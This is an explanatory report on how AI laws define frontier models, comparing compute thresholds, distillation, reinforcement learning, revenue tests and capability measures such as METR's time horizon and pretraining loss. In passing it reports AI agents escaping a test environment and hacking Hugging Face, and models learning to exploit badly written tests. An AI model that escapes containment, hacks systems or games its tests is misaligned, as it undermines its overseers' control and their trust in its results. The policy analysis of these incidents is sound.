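Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3 became the first to pass it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the figures in current laws, but lawmakers have kept copying them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the three now share a definition of the term.

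| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities | Enacted |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue of at least $500 million for the strictest duties | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Follows California | Enacted |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Follows California | Enacted |
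| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Follows California | Discussion draft in the US House |
| California's SB 1047, final version | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed in 2024 |

New York's law originally had a $100 million cost test too, and it covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both.

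The European and American thresholds differ in legal effect as well as size. The EU's creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut, and the European Commission can also apply the EU's strictest rules to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. Legislators excluded models below it in response to SB 53's opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A very capable model trained with little compute could therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but escape California's.

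The EU can also update its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission may change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition. Instead, starting in 2027, the Department of Technology will advise them on whether to redefine the law's scope, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

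Caputo expects the EU's threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office doesn't have the staff to test every general-purpose model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test, and the threshold is the clearest one available.

In October 2026 the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 became a political dispute in Washington. Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classified models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs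 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks added on 30 November that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed figure.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described the draft as a translation of policies that Anthropic had advocated for months. Safety advocates attacked the same bill for being too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Both complaints can be right, because a bill with a low threshold covers many models but can still impose only light duties on their developers.

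### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that warrant further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it early in development, and outsiders can verify it. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and would base the safeguards on the test results.

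Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach much the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI. Heim is a co-author, so the two defences aren't fully independent. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is essential for training, and that because it is expensive, a threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, who can't afford to reach it. They also want every threshold to include a procedure for updating it. They suggest that even without a formal threshold, a court could treat high training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm.

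Probably the best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. In the example above, the developer chooses the 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens in advance, so it can report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP months before there is a finished model to test. This gives the regulator time to arrange tests and the developer time to secure its computers. User numbers and evidence of real-world harm become available only after release.

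Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on grounds of cost against critics who would measure dangerous capabilities directly. It argues that without a compute threshold as a filter, somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that clearly pose no danger. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, couldn't afford this. The essay also argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to lie to the government about the compute, given the chance of getting caught.

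Compute is harder to check than these defences suggest, because EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures. Developers also keep training models after the first run ends. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both probably continue pretraining their existing models, in which case a model could start below a threshold and cross it later. A company would have to keep a running total of compute for each model and its successors, and the law would have to specify when an updated model counts as a new one.

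The larger question is whether the models trained with the most compute are still the ones that need testing. Transformer wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A compute threshold only has to be roughly right, since tests can clear a harmless model that exceeds it, but a dangerous model that falls below it may never be tested.

### How many models pass 10^26

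Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP will be larger, because it includes all of these.

The Center for Data Innovation calls this a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and worries that it weakens the distinction between frontier models and other capable ones. The objection is reasonable if the purpose is to watch for dangers that no earlier model has posed, but much weaker if it is to control a known danger. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help someone make a pathogen in 2026, a similar model will still be able to do so in 2030, when 200 others are more advanced.

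The burden would be limited because several of the models will come from the same company, which can reuse much of its safety work, and because the American revenue test reserves the strictest duties for the largest developers. The projections may also be too high. Most companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it and can be wrong by a lot. For example, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26.

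### Ability from reinforcement learning

Developers can also raise a model's capability with training that adds little to its total compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o through reinforcement learning. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%, and on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark it rose from 50% to 95%. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

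DeepSeek published a similar result for R1-Zero. The model scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. The same proportional increase would raise the total for the model in the earlier example from 1.8 × 10^25 to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly further above the EU threshold and still far below the American one.

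Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show the same effect across several models. Both companies published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means a better base model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, lists these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

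| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 had almost equally good base models, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but a lower score.

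Compute thresholds may come to reflect reinforcement learning better. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training couldn't keep up that pace for long, but it would soon make reinforcement learning a large part of total training compute, which a threshold could capture by counting all training. The total would still be a misleading proxy for capability if one FLOP of reinforcement learning continued to add more capability than one FLOP of pretraining.

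Caputo predicted in January 2025 that laws tied to pretraining would become outdated, because pretraining was reaching its limits and developers were turning to other methods. The claim about limits looks wrong. Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 for the three Sonnet models in the table but fell to 0.237 by the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. However, better pretraining methods also weaken the link between compute and capability, so the legal problem Caputo predicted arose anyway.

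Training compute doesn't measure the ability a model gains from tools and extra computing at inference. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

### Distillation and other uncounted compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student often learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. DistilBERT, an early example, had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher and took 3% as much compute to train, but kept 97% of the teacher's performance. Meta later trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with help from a larger model called Behemoth.

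A student's abilities depend on the compute used to train the teacher, to generate the teacher's outputs, and to train the student itself. Regulators typically count only the last of these. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student that performs nearly as well on most tasks. The teacher is above every threshold in the table of laws, while the student is below all of them. The student is also likely to reach far more users because it is cheaper to run.

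Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would fix this case, but it would also put every one of the teacher's students above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even a tiny model that can only sort emails. A rule on distillation therefore needs a further condition, such as a minimum size or a test of how much ability the student kept. Such a rule would also be hard to apply when a developer extracts another company's capabilities through an API without permission, as the House committees accuse Chinese developers of doing. The student's developer wouldn't know the teacher's training compute and would have a strong incentive not to find out.

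Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar issue. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and generating the synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. The EU counts such generation towards a model's total training compute, while Executive Order 14110 did not. Current counting rules don't clearly cover some newer methods. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used models to create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

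Reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also take compute to build and run. OpenAI researchers credited part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong "universal verifier." The rules that Epoch AI reviewed left out the compute spent on reward models, so a company could follow them honestly and still report a total that omitted much of the compute that made its model good.

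### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the fullest account, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports the same figure in English.

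Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article published the same day. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that pretraining loss now reflects a model's ability much better than training compute does. A developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore depend heavily on data centres while each of its models stays below the legal threshold.

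The word "most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable Claude models but not the next most capable ones.

The effect of a 10^26 FLOP threshold depends on whether a duty applies to a company or to a model. In 2025, SB 53's supporters told the California Legislature that the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. They described these companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models. Under this reading, a company with one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but duties tied to each frontier model wouldn't apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they are. A rival that trained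 equally capable models but never crossed 10^26 would fall outside the law entirely. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would still cover many of these models, though perhaps not the ones that used "considerably less" compute.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. If several models near the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, their training compute was less than ten times the proposed 10^25 threshold, not 100 times. Sacks's separate concern about start-ups remains plausible, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the price assumed earlier, which a well-funded young company can afford.

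McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. California was less specific, saying that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state could have meant either training compute or the kind or amount of harm, so the break-in is uncertain evidence against the compute threshold.

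Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. This makes a selfish motive less likely, although a company of Anthropic's size can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

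International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would face the same difficulty. backslashN fears that clusters too small for inspectors to notice may already be enough for dangerous models, or soon will be. Nesov is less worried, arguing that if the first version of Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Under the earlier assumptions, that would take 25,000 H100s almost four months, which would be difficult to hide. A further threefold gain in efficiency would cut this to about 8,000 chips over the same period.

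### Moving the thresholds

The simplest fix is to change the compute threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Transformer's essay proposed setting it above GPT-4's compute and below GPT-5's, then raising it if tests of the new models found nothing dangerous. Under this proposal, only a handful of companies would ever have to comply. Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold so that the law covers more of the capable models.

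Lowering a compute threshold over time serves a different purpose from raising it. If training became three times as efficient every year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering the same abilities. A threshold meant to cover only the newest and largest models would have to rise with the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 were growing four- to fivefold a year. Since no single threshold can do both, lawmakers could set two, a high one for early notice of unprecedented models and a lower one for controlling dangers that tests have already found.

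Someone also needs the power to update the threshold. The European Commission has it, while California's legislature has to pass an amendment each time. Frequent changes would make planning harder for developers, since a training run can take months and the threshold might change before it ends. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if better pretraining were the only thing changing. They won't be enough while developers also find new ways to use compute, because nobody knows how much each use adds to capability or how the uses interact. Giving reinforcement learning a higher weight than pretraining would be sensible in principle, but there is no agreed weight.

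### Thresholds relative to the leading models

A law could set a relative threshold that moves automatically, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This would stop the number of covered models from growing without limit, but it depends on figures that companies keep secret. It would also miss most of this year's Claude models if the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks suggests, because the threshold would then be 10^26.

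The comparison could instead use capability. The EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a similar definition for the United States, based on the abilities relevant to the risks. An efficient model could then no longer escape the rules because it used little compute. However, a developer might not know whether the rules applied until it had trained and tested the model, so the advantage of early notice would be lost. Hacker and colleagues' "moving target problem" would also return, since an older model could drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

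Pretraining loss is a possible middle way, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could make their loss look worse with little downside, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that optimize for high scores in unintended ways.

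Kaplan's first objection applies equally to compute when a law counts only pretraining. The second applies less to compute, because chip and electricity use leaves records that a company can't easily alter. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms and compute doesn't, so the two measures have different weaknesses and a regulator could ask for both.

### Revenue and cost tests

A revenue test can keep small companies out of the strictest rules. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version to $500 million. When a law requires both high compute and high revenue, the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. It cannot extend the rules to a capable model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

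The $500 million revenue test becomes more useful alongside a lower compute threshold. A law that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and kept the revenue test for its main duties would cover more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while sparing most of the start-ups that Sacks has in mind. Those duties would not apply to a small company with a very dangerous model, or to a research group that has no revenue and releases one for free. Requiring every developer above 10^25 FLOP to send the government a brief notice, whatever its revenue, would narrow that gap with little added burden.

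Cost tests like the one in SB 1047 have a different weakness. The price of compute tends to fall as chips improve, so a growing number of powerful models would cost too little to meet a fixed dollar threshold. More efficient training has the same effect. A cost test does protect developers who can't afford compliance, but revenue is a more direct measure of what a developer can afford.

California may rely less on its threshold in future. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the state tested every developer's models, it would face the cost that Transformer's essay warned about, and would probably need a way to decide which models to test first.

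Transformer also suggested an alternative trigger, which appeared in some versions of SB 1047. A model would qualify if it passed the compute threshold or had capabilities similar to those of models that did. The essay called this "a bit of a fudge", but the trigger addresses distillation, reinforcement learning and better algorithms, and developers with very large training runs would still have to give early notice. The trigger requires a test of whether two models have similar dangerous capabilities.

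## How capabilities are measured

A law that applies to models with dangerous capabilities requires a way to identify those models. The most direct method is to test a model on tasks drawn from a particular threat, such as making a pathogen. Researchers also use general measures, which rank models by overall ability but provide less information about any single danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based partly on a number that developers can measure before they finish a model.

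### One evaluation from start to finish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, outlines a test of how much an AI model helps novices with biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

The testers start from a threat scenario, in this case one where people with only basic technical training use a model to create and deploy a weapon. The scenario determines who should take part and what tasks they should do. Experienced virologists would be unsuitable because they might complete the steps without help. The tasks have to be safe stand-ins for the real steps but difficult in the same ways. A written quiz would be much cheaper, but someone can do well on it and still fail in a laboratory.

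The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses to discuss viruses would score badly, even if an attacker who got round the refusals could learn a lot from it. Testers therefore want a version that doesn't refuse, and participants need enough time and practice to use it well. Google DeepMind has let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, but testers sometimes get much less access.

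Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 novices take part. In the group with only a search engine, 4 of 40 complete the steps (10%). In the group that also has the model, 10 of 40 do (25%). The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the groups are small. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.083

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. The model might quadruple the success rate or might not help at all. With 160 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 23 points. A larger trial costs more and takes longer, though, and the developer may have released its next model before the trial ends.

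The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. If the second group has only a search engine, the test measures all the help that the model gives, but if it has last year's best AI model, the test measures only what the new model adds. A regulator who wants to know how much AI helps attackers overall needs the comparison with a search engine. The comparison with last year's model fits the reading of the EU's AI Act that Hacker and colleagues find most plausible, in which the most advanced models must significantly increase a risk.

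The last step is to judge the risk. In their safety frameworks, some developers describe in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. To decide whether a model has such a capability, the people judging the risk have to consider how closely the simulation resembled a real attempt and how many people might try one, as well as the increase from 10% to 25%. They then consider what company policy or the law requires.

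Cyber evaluations can follow the same steps and are easier to automate, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. The competition that tested AI agents on real software supplied tasks and a score, and one agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities. To judge the added risk, a regulator would also want to know how many of those vulnerabilities human experts or ordinary scanning tools find in the same time, and how many an attacker could exploit.

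### METR's time horizon

METR, the non-profit evaluator, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It collects software and research tasks of very different lengths and has skilled people attempt them to find out how long each one takes. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can take the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

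Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a k of 1 completes 50% of 4-hour tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. An employer who needs an 80% success rate could rely on it only for tasks of up to an hour, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may be content with 20%.

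The horizon isn't how long a model can work alone, since a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. MIT Technology Review thinks people have often misread METR's graph of horizons, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's original study used 170 tasks to compare 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Some tasks were very short, because the oldest models couldn't do anything longer. By early 2026, the set was running short of tasks long enough to challenge the leading models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less.

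In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR recounts predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been barely better than its predecessor or 13 times better. The interval was so wide because the test had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted them. METR had also often estimated how long those tasks would take a person instead of timing someone.

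On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In the earlier graph, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 57 hours in nine months, well over a working week. Timing enough skilled people on tasks that long is expensive, so METR will probably have to keep estimating some of the human times.

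The update also tests judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers, but judgement is harder to train this way. A long horizon on coding tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do elsewhere. The drawback of the new tasks is that people have to mark them.

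Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem after recalculating the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks. Under METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who measured the pace of progress by doublings of the horizon could mistake this unevenness in the scale for a sudden acceleration.

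### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models often have few tests in common, because developers stop using a test once it is too easy and new tests are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) proposes a statistical method for combining many tests into one scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and some of its staff took part.

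The method borrows from exam design, where it is called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The capabilities index applies the same idea to scores on whole tests, finding the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

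For example, suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard test has a difficulty of 3, and a is 1 for both. An old model scores 73% on the easy test, which implies an ability of 1. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which implies an ability of 3. Researchers can compare the two models without a shared test, as long as enough other models have taken both tests to establish how much harder the hard test is. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy test.

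Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't make GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI found that frontier models improved on the public index by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

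This acceleration may not extend to every skill. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of task, or because the data covered too short a period to reveal a change. The index is weak evidence for a regulator worried about pathogens unless laboratory skills improve at the same pace as coding.

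Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), the best publicly available model in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on this version, and an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3. Few results connect Anthropic's private tests to the public ones, so these scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders also can't reproduce the scores without the private tests.

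Like the time horizon, the index needs tests that are hard enough. On the easy test above, a model with an ability of 5 would score 99.3% and one with an ability of 7, 99.9%. On a 200-question test, that difference is about one question, which could easily be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. New tests can widen the gap again, but people have to write them faster than models learn to solve them.

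### Loss and perplexity

Training provides another measure, which doesn't depend on writing harder questions. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, its loss would be 1.03 and its perplexity 2.8. Its uncertainty would be about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

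Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or compress, a huge amount of data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and, starting with GPT-3.5, has used internal code kept out of the training data.

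| Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models start solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

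The evidence for this acceleration comes from only 13 models and one small dataset. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it held out little data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison of early models with later ones.

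### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. The essay's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set another limit and milestone.

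*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Pachocki's reasons for a limit on training. Pachocki argues that new and surprising capabilities emerge mainly from better compression, so a measure of compression could serve as a benchmark of general intelligence even if AI does most of the development work. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and developers may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki also thinks current methods of checking models are likely to get worse, so a limit would give researchers time to find replacements.

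OpenAI's leaders supported the idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would first have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

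The two leaders argue that developers need shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. However, the two leaders didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules, which leaves other developers little to agree to.

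Applying the same limit to every company also requires measuring loss the same way. Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total penalty of 120, but one company's system divides the page into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. The companies would still have to test their models on the same text, which they currently don't, and keep that text out of everyone's training data.

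It is harder to know which capabilities a given loss implies. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. So even with a perfect common scale, a regulator couldn't predict the loss at which a model would help someone make a pathogen. A limit on loss is therefore better suited to slowing general progress than to controlling one known danger.

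### Kaplan's objections and alternative

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the losses of the company's models and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) without human oversight. Loss is useful for this because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends. Kaplan has three objections to basing a limit on loss.

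Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most.

OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

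Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A company has more reason to do well on an ordinary test, because it can advertise a good score.

The third objection is that a limit meant to buy time for safety research could make models less safe, because it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. For instance, a model rewarded for passing a badly written test may learn to exploit the test.

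In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code, web pages and other text. If the same ratio applied to the public index's rise of 15 points a year, a limit would slow progress to about 8 points a year, roughly the pace before reasoning models.

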